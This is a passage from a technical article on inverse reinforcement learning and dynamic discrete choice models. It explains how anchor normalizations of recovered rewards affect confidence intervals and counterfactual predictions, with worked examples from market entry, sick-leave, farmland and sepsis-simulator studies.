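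*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an anchor can matter in practice. In a sepsis simulator with "no treatment" as the anchor, two of the paper's estimators had almost the same average error, 0.083, in the function used to compute the reward. That average weights states and actions by how often they occur in the data, and it hid a large difference in the error for no treatment, which was 489 for one estimator and 122 for the other. Both estimators subtract the no-treatment value from every other action's value, so their errors in the recovered rewards also differed, at 18.6 for the first and 4.8 for the second.

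#### A stable estimate of a false assumption

The assumed average can still be false. For the agent that receives 1 for each period in A and 0 for each period in B, the false anchor gave rewards of −9 for leaving A and +9 for leaving B. The sum-to-zero rule gives 0.45 for any action that ends in A and −0.45 for any action that ends in B. These rewards look more reasonable but are still wrong, because they attribute to the agent's actions what comes from the state. The correct average is 1 in A and 0 in B, which cannot be inferred from the agent's choices.

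Assuming that rewards average zero is often harder to justify than assuming that an anchor action's reward is zero. For example, it is hard to say why a firm's payoffs from entering a market and staying out of it should average zero in every state. With equal weights, the assumption also depends on how the analyst lists the actions. If a shop adds a product that nobody likes, the normalization raises the recovered rewards of all the other products, even if customers' feelings about them haven't changed.

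### Comparing policies without a normalization

Some questions have the same answer under every normalization. One is how much more reward one policy would earn than another in the environment that produced the data. Potential shaping changes the total discounted reward only by Φ of the starting state, whichever policy the agent follows, so the difference between the two policies stays the same.

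Here are the total discounted rewards of two simple policies in the two-state example, starting from A.

| Reward used | Always wait | Always act | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting fixed at zero | 0 | −4.34 | 4.34 |
| Sum-to-zero | 1.00 | −3.34 | 4.34 |
| Log of the policy | −6.93 | −11.27 | 4.34 |

An analyst can therefore use log π as the reward and skip the normalization. This also works for predicting the effects of removing an action, because every shaped version of the reward gives the same new policy and the same change in value. The transition law and discount factor must stay the same, since otherwise the shaping terms would not cancel.

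### Confidence intervals after machine learning

The error bounds for Deep PQR and GLADIUS do not give a margin of error for a particular dataset. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) derives confidence intervals for policy values, anchored rewards, and summaries of those rewards such as a replacement cost.

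Flexible learners smooth their estimates to avoid fitting noise. This introduces a bias that can shrink more slowly than the random error as the data grow. An interval that accounts only for random error then narrows around the wrong number.

*Debiased estimation* uses the records to estimate this bias and remove it. Suppose the analyst wants the value of a policy η with log π as the reward. The simple *plug-in* estimate fits the choice probabilities and the Q-function of η, then averages the resulting values over the starting states. The debiased estimate adds the average, over all records, of

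w(s) [η(a|s)/π̂(a|s) − 1] + w(s) [η(a|s)/π̂(a|s)] [log π̂(a|s) + β V̂(s′) − Q̂(s,a)].

Hats mark estimates, and w(s) is how often η would visit state s, with later visits discounted, relative to how often s appears in the data. The first term corrects the choice probabilities. Suppose η always acts in B, where the agent acts 20% of the time but the classifier estimates 18%. The estimated log probability is too low by log(0.20/0.18) = 0.105. The average of η/π̂ − 1 in that state is 0.20/0.18 − 1 = 0.111, so adding it reduces the error to 0.006. The second term corrects the Q-function by checking whether it satisfies its Bellman equation in the states that η would visit.

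After the correction, the remaining bias consists of squares and products of the original errors. With 10,000 records, errors of around 0.1 in the fitted functions leave a bias of around 0.01, about the size of the sampling noise. The theory requires errors somewhat smaller than 0.1. It also requires *cross-fitting*, in which the analyst fits the functions on one part of the data and computes the correction on another, so that errors aren't masked when a network memorizes the records it was fitted on. The analyst then computes a standard error from the spread of the trajectories' contributions to the estimate, and the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is a 95% confidence interval.

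Economists already had corrections of this kind for models in which the reward is a formula with a few parameters. *Locally Robust Semiparametric Estimation* (2016) reported that, for dynamic discrete choice, its correction greatly reduced bias and brought the coverage of confidence intervals much closer to the stated level. *Machine Learning for Dynamic Discrete Choice* (Semenova, 2018) extended the approach to models with many state variables. The newer work allows the reward to be any bounded function.

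#### How often the intervals contain the truth

Van der Laan and colleagues tested their intervals in a simulation with two continuous state variables and four actions, repeated 300 times for each sample size. The targets were the value of a fixed policy and the value of the policy an agent would adopt after losing one of the four actions.

| Target | Records | Plug-in bias | Debiased bias | Coverage of 95% interval |
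|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | 2,500 | 0.046 | 0.036 | 93.7% |
| Fixed policy | 5,000 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 91.3% |
| Fixed policy | 10,000 | 0.082 | 0.014 | 97.0% |
| Action removed | 2,500 | 0.115 | −0.028 | 90.0% |
| Action removed | 5,000 | 0.083 | −0.013 | 91.3% |
| Action removed | 10,000 | 0.064 | −0.009 | 94.3% |

The correction matters most in large samples. At 10,000 records, the plug-in bias for the fixed policy is 1.7 times the standard deviation of the estimate. If the estimates are roughly normal, an interval that ignored the bias would contain the true value only about 60% of the time for the fixed policy and about 40% for the other target.

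However, the simulation was a fairly easy test, because the classifier had the correct formula for the choice probabilities and the other functions were polynomials. The results therefore do not show how well the intervals work with deep networks. The simulation also did not test the intervals for anchored rewards.

### Sick days and sterilization

Van der Laan and colleagues also applied the method to two older economic studies. One was Gilleskie's 1998 model of employed men with an acute illness, who decide each day whether to go to work and whether to see a doctor. The reconstructed data cover 731 illnesses and 5,356 days. At a discount factor of 0.9, the estimated number of discounted visits per illness would fall by 0.225 (95% interval 0.198 to 0.251) if the men could not see a doctor in the first three days.

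The other was Hotz and Miller's study of contraception, with 2,104 couples. Removing sterilization as an option changed the estimated number of discounted births by −0.006, with an interval from −0.018 to 0.006. The change was small because most of the affected couples switched to temporary methods. This prediction assumes that couples who would have been sterilized behave like similar couples who were not, since sterilized couples leave the data.

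In both applications, removing an option increased the estimated value of the agent's policy. For the sick men, the increase was 0.38 at a discount factor of 0.9. This does not show that the restriction made them better off, because these values include rewards but leave out the taste shocks, which are often the reason for choosing an option with a low reward. In this model, removing an option can never raise the total payoff, which includes the shocks. Suppose someone faces a single choice between rewards of 0 and −1.39 and picks the lower one 20% of the time. Removing the lower one raises the average reward by 0.28 but lowers the total payoff by 0.22.

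The researchers also estimated the sick men's rewards, fixing the reward for working without seeing a doctor at zero. This table shows the reward for staying at home without seeing a doctor at the start of an illness, next to the change in value from restricting visits, which needs no anchor.

| Discount factor | Reward for staying at home | 95% interval | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.41 | −0.57 to −0.24 | 0.21 |
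| 0.90 | 0.18 | −0.08 to 0.43 | 0.38 |
| 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.15 to 0.77 | 0.38 |
| 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.35 to 1.37 | 0.41 |

The men appear to dislike staying at home if the analyst assumes they ignore the future, and to like it if the analyst assumes they are patient. Both results are statistically significant. The intervals are computed with the discount factor and the anchor held fixed, so they measure only sampling error.

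The anchor is questionable here because the model also assigns zero reward to a man who has recovered, which makes working through an illness no worse than being well. If seeing a doctor speeds up recovery, the model can only include the benefit of getting well sooner in the immediate reward for the visit.

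## What a wrong anchor does when the environment changes

The sick men's choices can't show whether working through an illness has zero reward, because a wrong anchor payoff fits those choices as well as the right one. A wrong anchor can cause errors when the analyst uses the recovered reward to predict behaviour after the environment changes, and the size of those errors depends on the change.

### The size of the error

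Suppose the anchor action really pays g(s), but the analyst assumes g(s) + e(s). The true reward r and the recovered reward r̂ explain the same choices, so they can differ only by potential shaping:

r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s′) | s,a].

For the anchor action, the left-hand side is g(s) + e(s) and the first term on the right is g(s). Cancelling g(s) and rearranging gives

Φ(s) = e(s) + β E[Φ(s′) | s,anchor].

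So Φ(s) is the discounted sum of the analyst's mistakes along the path of an agent that takes the anchor action forever.

If the mistake e is the same in every state, Φ equals e/(1 − β) everywhere, and the shaping term adds e to every reward. The agent collects that extra amount whatever it does, so predictions don't change. This argument fails when the anchor action is leaving for good, because an agent that leaves collects the payoff only once. With a discount factor of 0.9, overstating that payoff by 1 adds only 0.1 to the reward for each period of staying.

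A mistake that varies between states can do much more. In the two-state example, where acting moves the agent to the other state and β is 0.9, fixing waiting at zero gave rewards for acting of 4.23 in A and −5.62 in B. Now suppose that waiting in B really pays 1, while waiting in A pays nothing. Then e is 0 in A and −1 in B, so

Φ(A) = 0

Φ(B) = −1 + 0.9 Φ(B), so Φ(B) = −10.

Removing the shaping term from the recovered rewards gives the true ones:

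r(A,act) = 4.23 − 0.9 × 10 = −4.77

r(B,act) = −5.62 + 10 = 4.38.

With the zero anchor, the estimated reward for acting has the wrong sign in both states. The agent dislikes acting in A and does it to reach B, where waiting is pleasant, but the analyst infers that the agent likes acting in A and dislikes ending up in B. A smaller error in the anchor would also have produced the wrong signs, since the true reward for acting is negative in A if the reward for waiting in B is above 0.47, and positive in B if that reward is above 0.56.

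### The same anchor in a new environment

Suppose acting no longer changes the state. Neither action now affects the future, so the agent compares only the two immediate payoffs. The anchored reward predicts that it will act with probability 0.99 in A and 0.004 in B, but the true probabilities are 0.008 and 0.97.

The shaping term is to blame because it contains the old transition law. Writing E_old and E_new for averages under the two laws, we can split the recovered reward into two parts:

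r̂(s,a) = {r(s,a) + Φ(s) − β E_new[Φ(s′) | s,a]} + β {E_new[Φ(s′) | s,a] − E_old[Φ(s′) | s,a]}.

The first part is a shaped version of the true reward under the new law, so it predicts the right behaviour. The second part is a spurious payoff. In the example, acting in A used to lead to B, where Φ is −10, and now leads back to A, where Φ is 0. The spurious payoff for acting is 0.9 × 10 = 9 in A and, by the same reasoning, −9 in B. The size of this payoff grows with the change in the transition law and the variation in Φ between states.

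Other changes to the same environment have very different effects. This table compares the predicted probabilities of acting with the true ones.

| Change | Zero anchor: in A, in B | Truth: in A, in B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50%, 20% | 50%, 20% |
| Acting pays 1 more in both states | 68%, 47% | 68%, 47% |
| The reward for acting halves | 49%, 35% | 59%, 18% |
| The discount factor falls to 0.5 | 89%, 3% | 8%, 75% |
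| Acting leaves the state unchanged | 99%, 0.4% | 0.8%, 97% |

The zero anchor still gives correct predictions when the change is a bonus of known size. When the reward for acting is halved, however, it predicts a change in the wrong direction in both states. In state A, for example, the analyst thinks the halving removes half of a benefit, when it actually removes half of a cost.

### Which predictions survive

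A wrong anchor does not affect a prediction if every shaping term is still a shaping term after the environment changes. Kalouptsidi and colleagues express this as a matrix condition that covers almost any change economists simulate. For most of these changes, the analyst can check the condition using only the transition law.

A reward recovered with a wrong anchor still predicts behavior correctly when the change adds a known amount to the reward. If the government pays a firm a fixed sum to enter, that sum is added to both the true and the recovered reward, so they still differ by the same shaping term. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2013) proved this in *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit* for a firm that decides each period whether to be in a market. The predicted effect on the firm's value is also correct, because the potential raises that value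 by the same amount before and after the payment. Predictions also remain correct when an action is removed, as the previous section explained.

When a change in the environment multiplies every reward by the same positive number, which is like changing the size of the taste shocks, the predicted choices don't depend on the anchor. Kalouptsidi and colleagues credit this result to Norets and Tang (2014), in *Semiparametric Inference in Dynamic Binary Choice Models*. The predicted change in the agent's value does depend on the anchor, because the potential is multiplied too.

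A wrong anchor makes predictions unreliable when a change multiplies the reward of one action, in any model where actions affect the future. Rust's predictions of how Zurcher would respond to different engine prices illustrate this. If the price rises by a known amount, a mistake about the anchor doesn't affect the predictions. But if wages in the repair shop rise by 10%, and the cost of a rebuild depends on the engine's mileage in some unknown way, the change is 10% of an unknown quantity. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that the choices alone then don't determine the prediction. Rust's assumption that replacement costs the same at every mileage does determine it, but the prediction then depends on that assumption being right.

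With a wrong anchor, it is even harder to predict behavior when a new action is added. The prediction is correct only if the new action's payoff is a weighted average of existing actions' payoffs and its transitions are the corresponding mixture of those actions' transitions. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, and Norets and Tang, found that predictions are generally wrong when the transition law or discount factor changes.

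Norets and Tang also examined a different assumption, the distribution of the taste shocks. In Rust's bus model, this assumption considerably affected the estimated payoffs but could have little effect on predicted choices in most states, so doubt about the payoff estimates doesn't always extend to the predictions.

### A firm with something to sell

Econometricians have worked out what these results mean for market entry, where the usual anchor is being out of the market. Of the applied papers that Aguirregabiria and Suzuki list, most set the scrap value (what a departing firm gets for its assets) to zero, and others set the fixed cost of operating to zero.

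Kalouptsidi and colleagues simulate a firm with a scrap value of 10, an entry cost of 9, a fixed cost of 5.5 and a discount factor of 0.95. Demand can be high, medium or low. They then recover the payoffs under each of the two usual restrictions, using the exact choice probabilities and the true operating profits before fixed costs.

| Payoff | Truth | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
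|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the market | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Entering the market | −9 | 0.5 | −113.5 |
| Staying in, high demand | 8 | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Staying in, medium demand | 0.5 | 0 | 6 |
| Staying in, low demand | −5.33 | −5.83 | 0.17 |

The error formula reproduces the zero-scrap column. The mistake about the anchor is −10 for a firm in the market and zero for a firm outside it. Leaving puts the firm outside, where the mistake is zero, so the mistake counts only once and Φ is also −10 inside the market and zero outside. Entering moves the firm from outside to inside, so its payoff of −9 is recovered as −9 + 0.95 × 10 = 0.5, which makes a costly step look slightly profitable.

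The mistake is the same at every demand level, but it is not as harmless as a constant, because a firm outside the market has no scrap value to collect.

The next table gives the predicted probabilities of entering and of staying in when demand is medium. Before any change, they are 87.5% and 80.9%.

| Change | Truth: enter, stay | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost falls by 0.9 | 90.3%, 69.6% | 90.3%, 69.6% | 90.3%, 69.6% |
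| Entry cost falls by 10% | 90.3%, 69.6% | 87.3%, 81.4% | 99.8%, 0.4% |
| All three demand levels become equally likely next period | 87.0%, 80.2% | 87.0%, 80.2% | 87.0%, 80.2% |
| Entry cost falls to the level of a cheaper market | 95.1%, 36.9% | 90.8%, 66.7% | 100%, 0% |

The first two rows describe the same subsidy, since 10% of 9 is 0.9. An analyst who enters it as a sum of money gets the right answer from either false model. If the analyst instead enters it as a percentage and sets the scrap value to zero, the calculation takes 10% off a payoff of 0.5, which turns the subsidy into a tax of 0.05. In that model, the subsidy lowers the firm's value by about 0.3, while the true effect is an increase of about 5. With the fixed cost set to zero, the same percentage is worth 11.35, and firms repeatedly enter and leave the market to collect it.

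The reversed sign is partly due to an odd choice of numbers. With a scrap value of 10 and an entry cost of 9, a firm could enter, leave the next period and make a small profit. If the scrap value were 5, the recovered entry cost would be 4.25, which has the right sign but is less than half the true cost. The predicted effect of the subsidy would then be too small, but in the right direction.

The prediction in the demand row stays correct, unlike those under other new transition laws, because the potential depends only on whether the firm is in the market. A new law for demand therefore leaves the average potential unchanged, so it creates no spurious payoff.

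#### When the scrap value depends on the price of land

That protection disappears if the scrap value depends on the variable whose behaviour changes. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki simulate businesses, such as hotels or large stores, that must own land. Land prices affect the entry cost, fixed cost and scrap value. Two groups of markets are identical except that land costs 10 on average in one and 9 in the other.

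The researcher estimates payoffs in the expensive markets with the scrap value set to zero, then asks what firms there would do if land prices behaved as they do in the cheap markets. At any current price, a business owner should now expect to sell the land for less later. In the true model, incumbents therefore leave sooner and newcomers delay entry in the hope of cheaper land. Firms in the zero-scrap model instead become more likely to enter and stay at every price.

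This happens because the false anchor shifts the effect of land prices from the entry cost to the fixed cost. The true fixed cost rises by 0.03 for each unit of land price, but the estimated fixed cost rises by 0.17, and the estimated entry cost hardly depends on land prices. In the estimated model, cheaper land therefore means a lower fixed cost for years to come, which is a reason to be in the market.

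Averaged over land prices, the change would raise the true probability that an outside firm enters from 7.1% to 10.4%. The zero-scrap model predicts 15.1%. This predicted average moves in the right direction because land is cheaper after the change, and firms enter more often when land is cheaper.

The bias formula in Aguirregabiria and Suzuki has the same form as the spurious payoff above, with the error in the scrap value in place of Φ. They use it to sort published studies by whether the bias affects them. A study of how demand fluctuations affect concrete producers avoids the bias if demand doesn't affect the resale value of a plant. A study of exporters after a 20% devaluation avoids it only if a firm that leaves a foreign market has no foreign assets to sell.

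### Normalization or assumption?

According to Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, most papers on entry and exit call the zero a normalization but don't work out how it affects their results. The term is defensible because the zero never worsens the fit, and it never changes the prediction for known subsidies or removed actions. An analyst can't avoid the issue by settling the reward some other way, because any set of restrictions that yields a single reward is equivalent to fixing one action's payoffs at particular values, as Kalouptsidi and colleagues point out. A penalty on large rewards or a network's random starting weights also implies an anchor payoff that nobody chose.

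Kang and colleagues instead call the anchor assumption "strong". That description fits better when the transition law changes, and evidence from American farmland supports it.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues studied owners who decide each year whether to plant crops. An earlier model had set the non-monetary payoff of not planting to zero, however long the field had been out of crops. They replaced this restriction with data on land sales, using the price of a field as a measure of its value to the owner, V. Once V is known, the reward can be computed without an anchor. The estimates below are in dollars per acre, averaged over fields.

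| Years since last crop | Not planting, from land prices | Planting, with not planting fixed at 0 | Planting, from land prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2,380 | −722 | −1,229 |
| 1 | 470 | −2,584 | −1,119 |
| 2 or more | −455 | −5,071 | −4,530 |

A joint test rejected the zeros. The zero anchor also implies that planting after a year's rest costs more than three times as much as planting straight after a crop. When land prices are used, the two costs are about equal, which makes more sense because a fallow year restores the soil. The confidence intervals are very wide, though. The one for planting after a year's rest runs from −4,020 to −284.

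Under both sets of estimates, cropland eventually grows by about 5.7% if crop returns rise permanently by 10%. The returns come from outside data, so the change adds a known amount to the payoff.

The two disagree about a tax on fertilizer. Kalouptsidi and colleagues had no data on how much fertilizer a fallow year saves, so they raised the cost of replanting by 10% of the estimated benefit of leaving land fallow. The model based on land prices predicts that cropland will shrink by 16%. With the zero anchor, fallow land has no benefit on average, the tax becomes a subsidy, and cropland grows by 32%. (The printed formula for this experiment seems to have a sign reversed, since the paper's average estimates would give the opposite pattern.)

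Using land prices requires its own assumptions, above all that the price of a field equals its value to a typical owner, but an analyst can use evidence from the land market to argue for or against that. Kalouptsidi and colleagues found little guidance in the literature for the zero anchor. The evidence that does exist doesn't favour a constant value. For example, they cite earlier work on shipping that used demolition prices to show that a ship's scrap value varies dramatically with market conditions.

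Calling the anchor a normalization makes sense only with respect to a specific prediction. The term never applies to claims about the payoffs themselves, such as the claim that the agent in the two-state example likes acting in A.

### Carrying a reward to a new environment

Engineers also have reasons to change the transition law. A car company, for example, might record drivers on a test track but want a car that drives well in a city. Hao and colleagues study this problem, which they call *reward transfer*. They use the expert's choices from the source environment and transitions, possibly generated by poor behaviour, from the target environment. The two environments have the same reward but can differ in transition law, discount factor and temperature.

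The obvious method first estimates the anchored reward in the source environment, then solves the soft Bellman equation in the target as if that estimate were exact. Its weakness is that the first stage never solves its own equation exactly. In the two-state example, an estimate of V(A) that is too high by 1 violates the anchor equation by only 0.1, so training might well stop there. The recovered reward for acting would then be too high by 1 in A and too low by 0.9 in B, and the second stage would not correct either error.

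Hao and colleagues propose solving the two equations together. Their *coupled* method is a minimax problem in which one set of functions gives candidate values for both environments and another detects where those values violate the equations. Near the solution, this has the same effect as adding a correction to the target equation. The correction is the discounted sum of the source equation's violations along the path of repeated anchor actions. In the example, the violation is 0.1 in every period of waiting, so the correction is 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, which is the whole error in V(A). With this correction, small errors in fitting the source equation have no first-order effect on the target values.

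Errors in the estimated source transitions affect both methods, and the correction can't remove them. The coupled method also solves a larger problem and needs source data that covers the states a good policy would visit in the target environment. Hao and colleagues don't claim that it performs better in every sample.

Their guarantees apply to finite sets of candidate functions that include the true ones, and the main analysis treats the expert's policy as known. For both methods, the bound on the squared error in the target values shrinks as one over the square root of the number of records. The bound on regret is a multiple of the unsquared error, so halving the guaranteed regret takes 16 times as much data from both environments.

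The experiments use the sepsis simulator from the previous section, with 128 states and eight treatment combinations. The target environment has altered clinical dynamics. This table gives results with 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes, averaged over 10 datasets with 10 training runs each. The value error is the mean squared error over all states.

| Target temperature | Value error, sequential | Value error, coupled | Regret, sequential | Regret, coupled |
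|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.4 | 6.7 | 0.171 | 0.168 |
| 0.2 | 72.8 | 6.3 | 0.0595 | 0.0570 |
| 0.4 | 22.6 | 2.9 | 0.0554 | 0.0546 |

The coupled method removes roughly 90% of the sequential method's value error but only 1% to 4% of its regret. The sequential method chooses treatments nearly as well, and most of its error is in estimating how much those treatments are worth. The coupled method therefore adds little for someone who only wants a policy, but it helps a great deal in estimating how well patients would do under that policy.

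Neither method protects against a wrong anchor. Hao and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, both arrive at the same target values, which depend on the anchor payoff the analyst supplied. Given the false zero in the two-state example, the coupled method would make the same 99% prediction for A as the sequential one. The sepsis experiments use no treatment as the anchor and don't test what happens when its assumed payoff is wrong. A doctor presumably cares whether an untreated patient is stable or in shock, so a payoff of zero in both cases would be hard to defend.

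### Using a second environment to test the anchor

If a change in the environment makes a false anchor produce wrong predictions, data from the changed environment can reveal that the anchor is false. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's result on two environments, introduced in the opening section as an alternative to an anchor, shows that this is possible when the same reward governs both.

In the two-state example, let waiting pay an unknown amount x in A and y in B. By the error formula, the choices in the original environment imply

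r(A,act) − x = 4.23 − 9(y − x)

r(B,act) − y = −5.62 + 9(y − x).

Suppose the analyst also observes the agent in an environment where acting leaves the state unchanged. The log-odds there are differences in reward, −4.77 in A and 3.38 in B. Both equations give y − x = 1, so the analyst can reject the zero anchor and knows how wrong it was. Only a constant common to all four rewards remains unknown, and it doesn't affect any choice.

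The two equations agree, which is a useful check. If they had given different answers, no single reward could have explained both environments. The agent's tastes might then have changed, or the analyst might have the wrong transition law or discount factor.

A second discount factor provides a similar test. Suppose another agent in the original environment has the same tastes but a β of 0.5. It acts 8% of the time in A and 75% in B. Fixing its payoff for waiting at zero gives rewards for acting of −3.77 in A and 2.38 in B, compared with 4.23 and −5.62 for the patient agent. If the anchor were right, the two pairs of rewards would match. If the payoff for waiting in A stays at zero, they match only when the payoff for waiting in B is 1. The analyst must know both discount factors and be sure that the agents differ only in patience, so suitable data will be rare.

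If the second environment differs only by a known bonus for acting, the model predicts the same response under every anchor, so the new data can't show which anchor is right. For example, a company that changes a price by a known amount may find that its model predicts customers' responses very well, yet learn nothing about the anchor. To test the anchor, the company would need to change where an action leads, for instance by altering how quickly loyalty points expire.

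Sometimes one dataset contains several environments. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki suggest looking for a variable that affects how the state changes but doesn't enter the payoffs. Their example is the quality of local schools. Better schools raise the demand for homes, and so the future price of land, but may not affect a hotel's fixed cost, entry cost or scrap value at today's land price. Markets with good and bad schools then act as two environments with the same payoffs. If land prices evolve differently enough in the two, the hotels' choices determine all three payoff functions up to a constant. That is enough to predict the effect of a change in how land prices evolve, but not the effect of a new discount factor.

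The analyst can check from the data that school quality shifts land prices in the required way, but not that it stays out of the payoffs. Good schools might bring a hotel more visiting families, and an effect on measured operating profits would do no harm. It would be a problem if the schools also changed what a buyer would pay for the building.
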